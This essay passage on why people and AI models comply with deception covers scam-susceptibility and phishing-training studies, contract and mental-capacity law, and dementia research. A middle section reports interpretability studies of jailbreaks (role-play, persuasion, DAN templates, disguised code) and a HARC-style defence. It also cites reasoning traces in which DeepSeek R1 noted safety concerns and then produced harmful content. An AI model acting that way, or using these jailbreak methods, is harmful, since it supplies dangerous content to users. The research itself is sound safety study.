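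| | No telephone contact | Spoke and was suspicious | Spoke and trusted the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 441 (68.5%) | 97 (15.1%) | 106 (16.4%) |
| Average education | 16.0 years | 15.7 years | 16.4 years |
| Average financial literacy score | 74.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Average cognitive score | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Average scam awareness score (lower means more aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
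| Share with dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |

Of the 203 people who spoke to the caller, just over half trusted him or her. Nearly three-quarters of that group gave away personal information. The rest gave none, so it is less clear how far the caller had deceived them. Close to 5 per cent of all 644 participants gave the last four digits of their social security number.

The suspicious group had the highest average scores for both cognition and financial literacy. In financial literacy, it scored about seven percentage points higher than the trusting group, a statistically significant difference. In cognition, it differed significantly only from the people who had no contact with the caller. Education didn't differ significantly between the groups, though the trusting group had slightly more.

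The groups differed most clearly in scam awareness, which was lowest in the trusting group. It was still lowest in that group when Yu and colleagues excluded the 82 people with dementia, whereas the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer significant. The smaller sample may partly explain the loss of significance, but the result also suggests that general ability made little difference among people without dementia.

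People with dementia were less likely to speak to the caller, but much more likely to trust the story if they did. Of the 82 people with dementia, 19 spoke to the caller and 15 of those trusted the story. Of the 562 people without dementia, 184 spoke to the caller and 91 of those trusted the story. These differences roughly offset each other, so the overall rates of trust were similar, at 18 and 16 per cent. Nineteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and answering a telephone is only loosely comparable to taking in a message. But Yu and colleagues suggested that a person may need a certain level of cognitive ability to respond to any approach, honest or not.

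Most of the people who trusted the caller did not have dementia, but cognitive decline probably increases the risk. Phishing emails try to get people to click on a harmful link or give away a password. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a project that sent imitation phishing emails to adults in Florida without warning them. The paper links vulnerability to a combination of older age, lower cognition and a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease. Some researchers study susceptibility to scams as a possible early sign of dementia.

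The Chicago results also fit poorly with the Exeter account of repeat victims. In the trusting group, 6.7 per cent had previously reported being a victim of fraud, compared with 12.6 per cent of the suspicious group. The difference could easily be due to chance. Some people may also have learned from an earlier fraud, or some may not have reported frauds because they didn't recognise them.

Yu and colleagues thought real criminals would deceive more people, because the caller in their study claimed to be from an invented agency and applied little pressure. Their participants were also mostly white and well educated, so the figures may not apply to older Americans in general.

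### Lessons for 19,789 hospital employees

If awareness of scams protects people, teaching them about scams should help. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation sent them one imitation phishing email a month for eight months in 2023 and recorded who clicked on the link.

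The organisation had assigned employees at random to five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four, they saw a lesson about phishing, either a page to read or an interactive exercise. Some lessons gave general advice, while others explained the warning signs in the email they had just clicked on.

Across the ten emails in the trial, training reduced the average share of people who clicked by 1.7 percentage points, from about 13.8 to 12 per cent. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of employees clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, but nearly 31 per cent clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy.

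Training reduced clicks on one of the least successful emails, a warning about a login account, from 3.4 to about 1.1 per cent. It had no effect on clicks on the similar message about Outlook passwords. It also made almost no difference to the holiday email, which about 31 per cent of employees clicked on whether or not they had been trained. Opening a message about holidays is normal at work, so employees had to make a much smaller mistake to fall for this email than they would to fall for a stranger's request for money.

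Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once, and 3.5 per cent clicked at least four times. If every employee had been equally likely to click each month, about 64 per cent would have clicked at least once and about 1 per cent at least four times. Some people were therefore consistently easier to deceive, but retraining them wouldn't have solved the organisation's problem, because most people who clicked did so only once or twice.

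The trial is a limited test of knowledge because only people who clicked received a lesson, and Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the visits to a lesson ended within ten seconds. People completed fewer than a quarter of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Employees also had to complete a longer security course every year and could not simply close it. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. The dates were not randomly assigned, but this result is harder to explain by people skipping the lesson.

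Other large workplace trials have been similarly discouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a trial in which Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months. Employees who received lessons clicked more often than those who received none. Andrew Rozema and James Davis reported in 2025 that training had no significant effect on clicks among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Harder emails, however, raised the share who clicked from 7 to 15 per cent.

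Training has usually had better results in laboratory studies. After a lesson, people do better on security quizzes and are better at telling genuine emails from fake ones, although the improvement can disappear within a few months. In those tests, they know they are looking for fakes. An employee with forty emails to answer may know the same warning signs but not think to look for them.

A later experiment by Lain and colleagues supports this explanation. Lessons slightly reduced clicking, but no more than an email warning that anyone who failed another test would face consequences. The lessons may therefore help mostly by reminding people to be careful. That would also fit the telephone experiment by Bullée's group, in which the effect of warnings wore off quickly.

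### Which lies knowledge can expose

More able and better-informed people are probably harder to deceive on average, but not by enough to make them safe. Their advantage should be greatest when the message itself contains something they can recognise as false. The Office of Fair Trading report notes that scammers often copy earlier scams, so people can learn to spot a familiar one. For the same reason, the researchers expected an original scam to be unusually successful.

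Knowledge gives less protection against a false belief that the target can't correct from the message alone. Medical training doesn't help a doctor work out who sent an email about holidays, and even a security specialist has to check outside the email. HR Dive reports that the San Diego researchers recommended technical protection instead, including two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. A password manager compares web addresses, so it doesn't depend on anyone being alert. Troy Hunt's password manager correctly didn't fill in his password on the fake site, and he would have been safe if he had been unable to type it in himself.

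Someone who knowingly complies with a scam already knows at least something about it. The Office of Fair Trading report recommends telling people that nobody wins against a scammer. That might have stopped the person who sent £12, by convincing them that the chance of a prize was zero rather than small. It would probably be less effective with someone who hides the letter from her husband so that he can't talk her out of replying.

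## What measurements inside models show about compliance

Compliance rates don't show whether a model missed the danger in a request or registered it and helped anyway. Researchers can question people afterwards, as Milgram did, but have to rely on their answers. A model is a program, so anyone with a copy can record the numbers it computes between receiving a request and responding.

### Turning activations into a score

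A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in a series of stages called layers. A small model has about 30 layers, each with several thousand activations per token.

Researchers look for a pattern across all of a model's activations because no single number represents "harmful" on its own. They give the model perhaps 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, record the activations at the same point in each, and average each group. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction that separates the groups.

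Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 3). The direction from harmless to harmful would be (2, −2). To score a new request at (2, 1), researchers can use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. The new request has a similarity of 0.99 to the harmful average and 0.71 to the harmless one, a difference of 0.28, so it counts as harmful.

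Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether its responses change. This technique, called steering, is a stronger test than a score, because a score might only reflect something that tends to accompany harm.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups might represent either harm or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harm from refusal by examining mistakes made by versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with seven or eight billion parameters. They collected harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that the models refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy.

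Researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the whole input, which follows markers that chat software adds to show that the user has finished. At the end of the message, the activations for harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, even when the model went on to accept them. After the markers, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

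Zhao and colleagues defined a request's harmfulness score as

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{harmful}})-\cos(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $h^l$ is the activation at the end of the user's message in layer $l$, and the two $\mu^l$ terms are the harmful and harmless averages in that layer. The score averages the calculation from the two-number example over all the layers. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful average. The researchers call the score the model's "belief" about harm, but it measures resemblance to examples that people have labelled.

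Steering with either direction could make models refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94 per cent of the time and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. To tell the two effects apart, the researchers added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction changed answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

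This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request, although the two directions weren't tested in quite the same way. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to the whole input because it had little effect otherwise. They also had to reword the question for different models, which sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

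### How jailbreaks affect the two signals

Zhao and colleagues then scored three kinds of successful jailbreak. Some added a string of apparently meaningless characters, some were persuasive rewrites of the kind Zeng and colleagues had developed, and others used ready-made templates, such as one giving the model a foul-mouthed persona. The table shows the percentage of these jailbreaks that each model's own score still classed as harmful.

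| Model | Meaningless characters | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 | 41.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

When a model complies despite a positive score, it resembles the clerk who saw the bad signature and knowingly paid anyway. Compliance with a negative score looks more like the result of a false belief. Persuasion seems to have worked in both ways, since 58 per cent of the successful persuasive prompts got a negative score on Llama 2 and 25 per cent did on Qwen2.

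But a negative score is an uncertain sign of false belief. In a con, the victim is wrong about who is asking or why, and the score doesn't measure beliefs about either. A model that misunderstood the request might produce the same score. Persuasive rewrites can also make the request milder, in which case a lower score may be correct. Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by their stock phrases, so some of the jailbreaks they counted as successful may have produced harmless responses. They also set the threshold at zero but acknowledged that another value might be better, so the percentages are approximate.

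The DAN and grandmother jailbreaks left it unclear whether a model had mistaken a dangerous request for a story or had registered the danger and complied. Chowdhury, Chang and Li studied this in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026). They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into four role-play prompts. The models refused between 41 and 99 per cent of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and the set of requests, and at most about 10 per cent with it.

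The researchers measured how much of the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests remained under role-play, with 1 meaning all of it. When role-play had stopped the model from refusing, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained where the response began. When the model still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained where the response began. These figures come from the later layers of three of the models.

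Adding the missing difference back made the models refuse again, and under the best settings it did so in every case. However, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on the same requests they had used to calculate the difference. A related edit raised Gemma 2's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 percentage points. The edits therefore show that these activations influence refusal, but they don't restore a model's ability to tell which requests it should refuse.

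This pattern suggests that the model complies knowingly, because the harm signal is strong at the request and has faded by the time the model responds. However, activations at the request can't reflect anything later in the prompt, and some of the role-play instructions came after it. A nurse who was alarmed by an order and then accepted a reassuring explanation would show the same sequence, and she would have a false belief by the time she acted. Zhao and colleagues measured activations at the end of the user's whole message, so their results are less open to this objection.

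### Linking recognition to refusal

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, an obvious remedy is to train it so that the harmfulness signal triggers the refusal signal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARC*, after measuring both signals in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In Llama, DAN prompts left the harmfulness signal high but lowered the refusal signal. Requests that another model had rewritten to evade the safeguards lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal high, and requests disguised as computer code lowered both. The pattern was less clear in Qwen, where DAN prompts and rewritten requests both produced moderate to high levels of both signals.

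The researchers also measured activations over the first 32 tokens of the response. The harmfulness signal was strong there, even for rewritten requests that Llama had appeared to represent as harmless before it began responding. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content while generating it. This would be like a fraud victim realising the mistake while counting out the banknotes and carrying on. But the researchers had defined the signal at this stage by comparing harmful responses with harmless ones, so a harmful response would probably score highly whether or not the model recognised the harm.

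Their training method, also called HARC, raises both signals for harmful requests and neither for harmless ones, before and during the response. On Llama 3.1, it cut the average success rate of four jailbreak methods from 43 to 9.2 per cent. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples cut it to 15.7 per cent, but made the model refuse 24 per cent of a set of harmless requests, compared with 3.5 per cent after HARC. The link between the signals therefore seems to improve refusal training, especially by reducing refusals of harmless requests.

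The success rate of persuasion, one of the four methods, fell from 65.5 to 1 per cent. If persuasion worked mainly by hiding the harm, linking the recognition of harm to refusal should have done little to stop it. The drop is only weak evidence that the original model had recognised the harm, because HARC also strengthens the recognition itself and ordinary refusal training reduced persuasion's success rate to 3.7 per cent.

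The main exception was disguised code, whose success rate fell only from 35 to 29 per cent. Chua and colleagues explain that such prompts produce little harm signal for the training to link to refusal. They leave open the problem of a "genuinely deceived" model, which represents both the request and its own response as harmless.

### Harm or familiar wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, question whether such measurements detect harm at all. They trained probes, simple classifiers that sort requests by the activations they produce in the model. The probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on requests from familiar collections but did much worse on new ones. One probe for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was 99.4 per cent accurate on familiar requests but detected only 0.4 per cent of the harmful requests in another collection.

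The researchers then replaced the dangerous part of each harmful request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so instructions for making a weapon might become instructions for making bread. A probe for the smaller Llama 3.1 correctly labelled only about 21 per cent of these requests as harmless, but 96 per cent after the researchers reworded them. The probe had apparently learned how the harmful requests in its training examples were phrased.

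This objection applies only partly to the harmfulness score. Wang and colleagues mainly used the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal of refusal rather than harm. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the activations would change the model's judgement. The matched pairs in the role-play study also weaken the objection, because both requests in a pair have the same form. However, the researchers wrote the harmless versions themselves, and nobody checked them independently.

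But the harmfulness score has a similar weakness. On a collection of unfamiliar texts, Qwen2's score flagged only 20 to 51 per cent of the harmful ones, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added some examples of the same kind to the harmful average, it flagged 83 to 95 per cent. A low score may therefore mean only that the averages included no similar texts, which is another reason not to treat it as proof that a model was deceived.

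When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether harmful requests were safe, the models classified 96.5 to 99.8 per cent correctly. The researchers concluded that the probes were at fault rather than the models' understanding. A model that recognises harm when asked may still miss it during a jailbreak, but the result makes it less plausible that these models failed because they had no grasp of harm.

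Models can also recognise harm when asked and still help with it. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared open models' ratings of various harms with their responses to requests for practical guidance. The models identified the harm but gave guidance anyway in 79 per cent of the surveillance cases and 4 per cent of the trafficking cases. This resembles knowing compliance, but a model might, like a person, disapprove of workplace surveillance without thinking it should refuse all help with it.

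Most replications cover small models. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports a similar split between recognising harm and refusing in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Chua and colleagues found broadly similar directions in five families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, although in some families the two signals were harder to separate before the response began. Their training method also worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but those runs tested the defence, not whether each jailbreak changed the same signals as in the small models.

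Recording a model's activations requires a copy of the model. Outsiders can't repeat these measurements on the three models in the 2026 persuasion experiment because the developers don't release copies. Researchers have mostly measured models that are smaller and older than the chatbots people now use.

### What written reasoning adds

When outsiders can't measure a model's internals, the closest substitute is a reasoning trace, the text that some models write before they respond. Meincke and colleagues found comments on the persuasion in some traces, including "The user is trying to butter me up". They don't report how many traces contained such comments or whether the models then complied.

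A model can also notice flattery without recognising that a request is dangerous, just as a shop assistant can know that a customer is flattering her and see nothing wrong with what he wants to buy. The trace shows that the model identified the tactic, which is evidence that it didn't entirely miss the social side of the conversation. To be evidence that the model complied knowingly, the trace would also have to show that it recognised the harm.

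In one of the DeepSeek R1 traces that Millière collected, the model wrote that it needed to check for "any safety concern" and then produced the harmful content. In another, R1 concluded that it should refuse to write a hateful tirade, but its response included the tirade sentence by sentence, with comments on what was wrong with each. These are a few striking examples from one model, so they don't show how often this happens. Chowdhury and colleagues cite similar findings from role-play jailbreaks, in which models acknowledged the risk in their reasoning and then complied.

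A reasoning trace may not show what drives the response. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, and has learned from human writing how careful reasoning usually sounds. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on examples of good reasoning and partly by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable answers. Neither kind of training directly rewards a model for describing its own workings accurately. A remark about safety in the trace might therefore be a habit of style, with little effect on what follows.

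The response also depends on the user's original message, so a flattering or urgent phrase can affect it even if the trace omits or explicitly dismisses that phrase. Meincke and colleagues suspect something like this, because persuasion still worked on models that reasoned first. But reasoning was on throughout the main experiment, so the results can't show how much more or less the same models would have complied without reasoning.

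Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace affects the response by changing the trace and seeing whether the response changes, much as steering experiments do with activations. For example, they could delete the remark about safety or replace it with a firm decision to refuse. Millière instead judged from what R1 wrote that its remarks had little effect.

People's accounts of their own behaviour can be unreliable too, but the studies of scam victims, nurses and Milgram's participants had no measurements from the moment of decision to check them against. Nor could researchers have directly increased a nurse's suspicion slightly and repeated the telephone call.

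## When law and medicine treat being deceived as a sign of not understanding

Courts and doctors sometimes have to decide whether a deceived person understood what he was doing, and they have no equivalent of a language model's recorded activations to examine. They usually assume he understood, but they make exceptions. A judge deciding whether a signature is valid has different reasons for making an exception than a doctor looking for early signs of dementia.

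### Signing the wrong document or signing for the wrong reason

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of fraud against someone who signs a document. With fraud in the factum, the deceiver lies about what the document is. With fraud in the inducement, the victim knows what the document is but signs it because of a lie about something else, such as what he will get in return. English lawyers call the defence against the first kind *non est factum*, Latin for "not my deed".

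Suppose a salesman visits Mr Brandt, a nearly blind baker who is alone in his shop. The salesman asks him to sign what he says is a receipt for brochures, and pretends to read it aloud. The paper is a promissory note, a written promise to pay $6,000. The salesman sells the note to a finance company that knows nothing about the lie, and disappears. This is fraud in the factum, so the signature is void. Mr Brandt owes nothing, and the finance company bears the loss.

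Now suppose the salesman reads the note out accurately. Mr Brandt knows that he is promising to pay $6,000, and signs because the salesman says he will deliver a new oven on Monday, but there is no oven. This is fraud in the inducement, which makes the deal voidable. Mr Brandt could cancel the deal if the salesman still held the note, but the finance company now holds it, so he has to pay.

In the first version Mr Brandt misunderstood what he was doing, whereas in the second he had a false belief about the salesman, much like the bank clerk with the forged letter. If a court applied the same distinction to the clerk who wired money for Stanley Rifkin, or to the Indiana students who typed in their passwords, it would treat them as having understood what they were doing.

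American states have adopted this distinction in section 3-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-305* lets someone who signed a note refuse to pay even an innocent holder if fraud led him to sign with "neither knowledge nor reasonable opportunity to learn" of its character or essential terms. Duress and lack of legal capacity are separate defences in the same section, so a signer who was coerced can escape payment without claiming that he misunderstood anything.

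The code's official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes, gives the example of someone who thinks he is signing a receipt. The defence also covers someone who knows he is signing a promissory note but doesn't know its essential terms. That could include Mr Brandt if the salesman had told him the amount was $600. Courts consider a signer's intelligence, education and ability to read English when deciding whether he had a reasonable opportunity to learn what the document was and what its essential terms were. They also consider whether he seemed to have to act without delay, so urgency can help to excuse his mistake.

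English judges had worked out much of this a century earlier. In *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869), an elderly man signed the back of a bill of exchange, which made him liable for the money, after someone told him it was a guarantee. Mr Justice Byles said that when a blind or illiterate man signs a contract that has been falsely read to him, his signature has no force if the real contract is of an altogether different nature and he has not been careless. Byles explained, in a passage that an Illinois court later quoted, that "the mind of the signer did not accompany the signature". The court approved this test but ordered a new trial.

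Later judges kept the exception narrow. In *Howatson v Webb* (1907), a man signed a mortgage after being told the papers were deeds relating to a property. They did relate to that property, so Mr Justice Warrington held that the man had been wrong about their contents but not about what kind of documents they were.

The leading English case is *Saunders v Anglia Building Society (Gallie v Lee)*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1970. Mrs Gallie, aged 78, wanted to help her nephew raise money, and agreed to give him her house if she could live there rent-free for life. The nephew and his friend Mr Lee brought her a document and told her it carried out this agreement. She had broken her glasses and signed without reading it. The document recorded a sale to Lee, who borrowed £2,000 against the house and didn't keep up the repayments.

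She lost because the judges did not think the document she signed was different enough from the one she had in mind. She was wrong about who would get her house and on what terms, but she knew she was signing it away so that someone could raise money on it. According to the summary of *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* on the legal website swarb.co.uk, the judges limited the defence to people who can't read because of blindness or illiteracy, or who, through no fault of their own, can't really understand a document without an explanation.

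People occasionally win such cases. In one reported by Estates Gazette, a man who could not understand English had relied on the people around him when he signed a transfer, and the court accepted that he had been careful. In SierraLII's *Peter Macauley and Janet Hallowell* (1963), a woman in Sierra Leone signed away her property believing she was giving a guarantee. A court accepted her account and declared the property hers, and an appeal court upheld that decision on Byles's reasoning.

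But contract law is an imperfect guide to what people understand, because judges also have to decide which of two innocent people should lose money. If Mr Brandt, the nearly blind baker, had had good eyesight and signed the supposed receipt without looking at it, he would have been just as wrong about it, but he would probably have had to pay. Simon Connell argues in *Not My Doctrine?* that the general explanation of *non est factum* doesn't satisfactorily account for its use in contracts. Contract law normally goes by what people appear to agree to, whatever they privately think.

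### Unwise decisions and the capacity to make them

The law on mental capacity deals more directly with understanding. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, courts must start by presuming that adults can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice. An unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity.

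Understanding and weighing are separate parts of the capacity test, so someone may fully understand a warning and still lack capacity because he can't use it to decide. Millière attributes this kind of failure to language models when he says their problem is one of judgement. But a person who can weigh a warning is free to ignore it. The law firm Kingsley Napley advises families that a relative who passes the test can still decide for himself, even if he keeps giving money to fraudsters.

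The Act also requires an impairment of the mind or brain, so being deceived is never enough on its own to show incapacity. The banker Shan Hanes sent $47.1 million to fraudsters, but even that would not show incapacity under the English test without evidence of such an impairment. The American court that sentenced him treated him as responsible for payments he made while being deceived.

In 2019 Mr Justice Cobb of the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack capacity, ruled on two people with learning disabilities who kept taking risks online. According to Wrigleys' *How should capacity to use social media be assessed?*, a woman known as B had sent intimate pictures and personal information to strangers, and social workers suspected that she had also sent money. Attempts to assess her capacity had produced inconsistent results. A man known as A had also continued despite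 offers of help. No5 Barristers' Chambers' *How can mental capacity be assessed in the online sphere* (2019) presents the problem as whether they were making impulsive or unwise decisions or were unable to understand and weigh the risks.

In *Re A*, Cobb listed what a person needs to understand about social media (reproduced by Mental Health Law Online), including that pictures may spread to strangers, that people online may lie about who they are, and that they may exploit someone sexually or financially. He found that neither A nor B had the capacity to make decisions about using social media at the time.

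These are general facts about other people, and someone who knows them can still fail to spot a liar. Troy Hunt knew all of them well enough to teach them when he gave his password to a fake website. The test is whether a person can understand that they might be deceived and use that knowledge, and someone who can do both may still be deceived.

Judges don't always agree with doctors about who meets this standard. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection judge reaches different conclusion to psychiatrist on capacity* describes the case of AA, a young autistic man with an attachment disorder and borderline cognitive deficits. His psychiatrist argued that he lacked the capacity to use the internet, partly because he had a "very powerful urge and need to form relationships". The local authority agreed with the psychiatrist, but Mr Justice Keehan found that AA had capacity. Someone with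 a strong urge to trust people may make bad decisions and still be able to understand the risk.

A and B's cases were mostly about sexual exploitation, but Australian tribunals have dealt more directly with repeated fraud. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2024) discusses a woman in Victoria, known as EAD, who spent her whole allowance on people who pretended to be her friends or lovers. Others had tried to explain the deception and offered her different activities, but she kept paying these people. The tribunal found that her disability prevented her from perceiving and understanding the deception.

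The tribunal nevertheless let her continue on a small scale. An administrator, who managed her money, gave her $150 (then about £80) a fortnight to spend as she wished, even on scammers, and checked any larger request. The tribunal accepted that the conversations gave her real pleasure and that she wanted to continue them even after people had told her the truth. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that she didn't understand. If she couldn't understand that she was being deceived, her wish to continue was partly a wish for friends who didn't exist. But she may also have valued the conversations whoever was writing to her, and cutting her off would have taken them away.

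In another Australian case, described in *Assessing Capacity* (2023), a woman known as NB and her husband had inherited about $700,000. She spent or committed all but $75,000 to $80,000 of her share in an online romance scam. Despite strong evidence of fraud, she kept sending money for a car she believed a famous musician had given her, while her family helped with her living expenses. There was also medical evidence of mild cognitive impairment that affected her financial judgement. The tribunal weighed all of this and found that she could not manage her finances.

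It is hard to tell how much the fraud itself contributed to that finding. Many healthy people have paid romance scammers, and many people with mild impairment still manage their money well, so either fact alone would have been weak support for the finding. Together, the payments suggested that the impairment affected her real decisions, and the medical evidence gave a reason to think that the payments were not due only to loneliness or a skilled liar.

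Families and courts also consider what a victim does after learning the truth. In a case published by Queensland Judgments, a woman known as RGB said she had wanted love, had learned her lesson and had sent scammers nothing for two years. Her son's solicitor pointed to more recent payments, including one of $13,000. The son believed she had earlier promised to stop and then disguised her transfers with different descriptions. If he was right, the disguise is poor evidence of confusion, because she would have had to understand what her family objected to in order to hide it.

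A finding of incapacity isn't necessarily permanent. Investment Executive reports that a Canadian court allowed a man under guardianship to try to prove he could manage his own property, even though he had fallen for several scams and his mother feared he would fall for more.

### Low scam awareness and later dementia

Doctors take an interest in deception because someone who becomes easier to deceive in old age may be developing dementia. Patricia Boyle and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019. They gave a questionnaire to 935 older people without dementia, then tested their thinking and memory every year for about six years on average, according to Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia*.

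On the questionnaire, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with five statements, which Penn Memory Center lists. One was "If something sounds too good to be true, it usually is". Others were about answering calls from unknown numbers and having difficulty ending a call. A higher score meant lower awareness of scams.

About 16 per cent of the participants developed Alzheimer's dementia, and another 255 developed mild cognitive impairment. 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (2019) gives a hazard ratio of 1.56 for dementia (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.01), which means that the rate of developing dementia was about 56 per cent higher for each extra point on the questionnaire. According to Physician's Weekly, the ratio for mild cognitive impairment was 1.47, and both results held after the researchers adjusted for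 cognitive test scores at the start. The researchers also examined the brains of 264 participants who died, and found more signs of Alzheimer's disease in those who had been less aware of scams.

A hazard ratio of 1.56 is useful for studying groups but much less useful for predicting whether one person will develop dementia. Suppose someone has a 16 per cent chance of developing it over six years. Raising the rate by 56 per cent brings that chance to about 24 per cent, so roughly three in four people with the higher score would still not develop dementia in that time. Boyle told the Associated Press (2019) that mistakes in complex decisions don't necessarily mean someone will develop dementia, though they may be a reason to ask whether the person needs help.

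The same group later estimated how much earlier dementia might begin. Boyle, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, followed 1,092 people with an average age of 81 for about five years, during which 188 developed Alzheimer's dementia. Their model has the form

$$\log T = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the age at diagnosis, $X$ is the scam score and $\varepsilon$ is the variation that the score doesn't explain. They estimated $\beta_1$ at −0.039, so each extra point multiplies the expected age at diagnosis by $e^{-0.039}$, or about 0.96. For people with a low score of 1.6, the model gave an average age of 98.2. A score of 3.6 is two points higher, which reduces that age by about 7.5 per cent, to 90.9.

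The seven-year gap is less certain than it sounds because most participants had not developed dementia by the end of the study, and the model had to estimate when they would. Many people will die before reaching the predicted age of 98. But the association persisted among the 770 people who had no cognitive impairment at the start, with an estimated gap of nearly seven years.

The 2025 results come from the same long-running Chicago project as the 2019 study, so they are not an independent replication. Most of the project's participants are white. Research elsewhere has been mixed. Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021), in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, reported a link in older Japanese adults. *Practical judgment in aging* (2026) found no difference in susceptibility to scams between people who were unimpaired, worried about their memory or mildly impaired.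 It had only 93 participants, about 30 in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The questionnaire also doesn't record whether anybody was deceived. A lonely person who enjoys talking to strangers will answer more calls, whether or not his brain is healthy. Recupero (2023), a forensic psychiatrist, cites research linking financial exploitation of older adults to low social support. But Yu and colleagues found that people with worse scores were more likely to engage with the caller from the invented government agency, so the questionnaire does measure something relevant to real fraud.

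Boyle and colleagues think that early brain changes weaken judgement before they cause obvious memory problems. To recognise a scam, people have to detect bad intentions, control their emotions and resist pressure, as well as understand what they hear. In their 2025 sample, the correlation between scam scores and general cognition was only −0.27, so cognition accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the scores. If the researchers are right, low scam awareness can be a sign of disease in someone who still understands language, money and fraud.

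### Gullibility and intellectual disability

Unlike dementia, which is a change from how a person used to think, intellectual disability begins in childhood. Psychiatrists diagnose it from poor intellectual functioning together with difficulty in everyday life. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, also describes gullibility as a common feature and warns that people with the condition may be easily led and at risk of fraud, abuse and false confessions. But gullibility is not a diagnostic criterion, so a psychiatrist can't diagnose intellectual disability just because someone keeps falling for tricks.

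Stephen Greenspan wanted gullibility to have a larger role in diagnosis. He argued that intelligence tests measure the ability to do schoolwork better than the ability to notice social danger, and that this second ability often determines whether a person can live safely without help. Someone might score slightly too high for a diagnosis, yet hand over his wages every week to a neighbour who calls him a friend. Greenspan thought psychologists should look for this kind of failure directly.

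Greenspan's proposal has an obvious difficulty, which his own losses to Bernard Madoff illustrate. He explained gullible behaviour by the situation and by the person's thinking, personality and emotional state, and of these only thinking has much to do with understanding. A lonely man who pays a neighbour for company may know that the friendship is false and still prefer it to being alone.

Some people with intellectual disability have also learned to go along with others because parents, teachers and carers rewarded them for it. Their compliance may reflect how people have treated them more than what they understand. Hutchinson (2025), in *Court of Protection case update*, describes a 31-year-old woman, called Stitch in court, who has a mild intellectual disability and an IQ of 52. She has difficulty processing information, but her vulnerability came from a need to be liked. Explaining a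 stranger's motives more clearly might help her process the information but do very little about that need.

A psychologist therefore needs to find out why someone was deceived. One way is to describe a stranger making the same offer to somebody else and ask what the stranger might want. If the person can't imagine a dishonest motive even then, he probably lacks some understanding of deception. If he recognises the trick but gives in when a friendly stranger asks him, the cause is more likely to be loneliness, habit or pressure.

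### Repetition, change and other evidence

Under the Mental Capacity Act's official code of practice, repeated unwise decisions that expose someone to serious harm or exploitation can justify a closer look, as can a single unwise decision that is out of character. Neither proves that the person lacks capacity, and anyone who investigates should also consider the person's past decisions.

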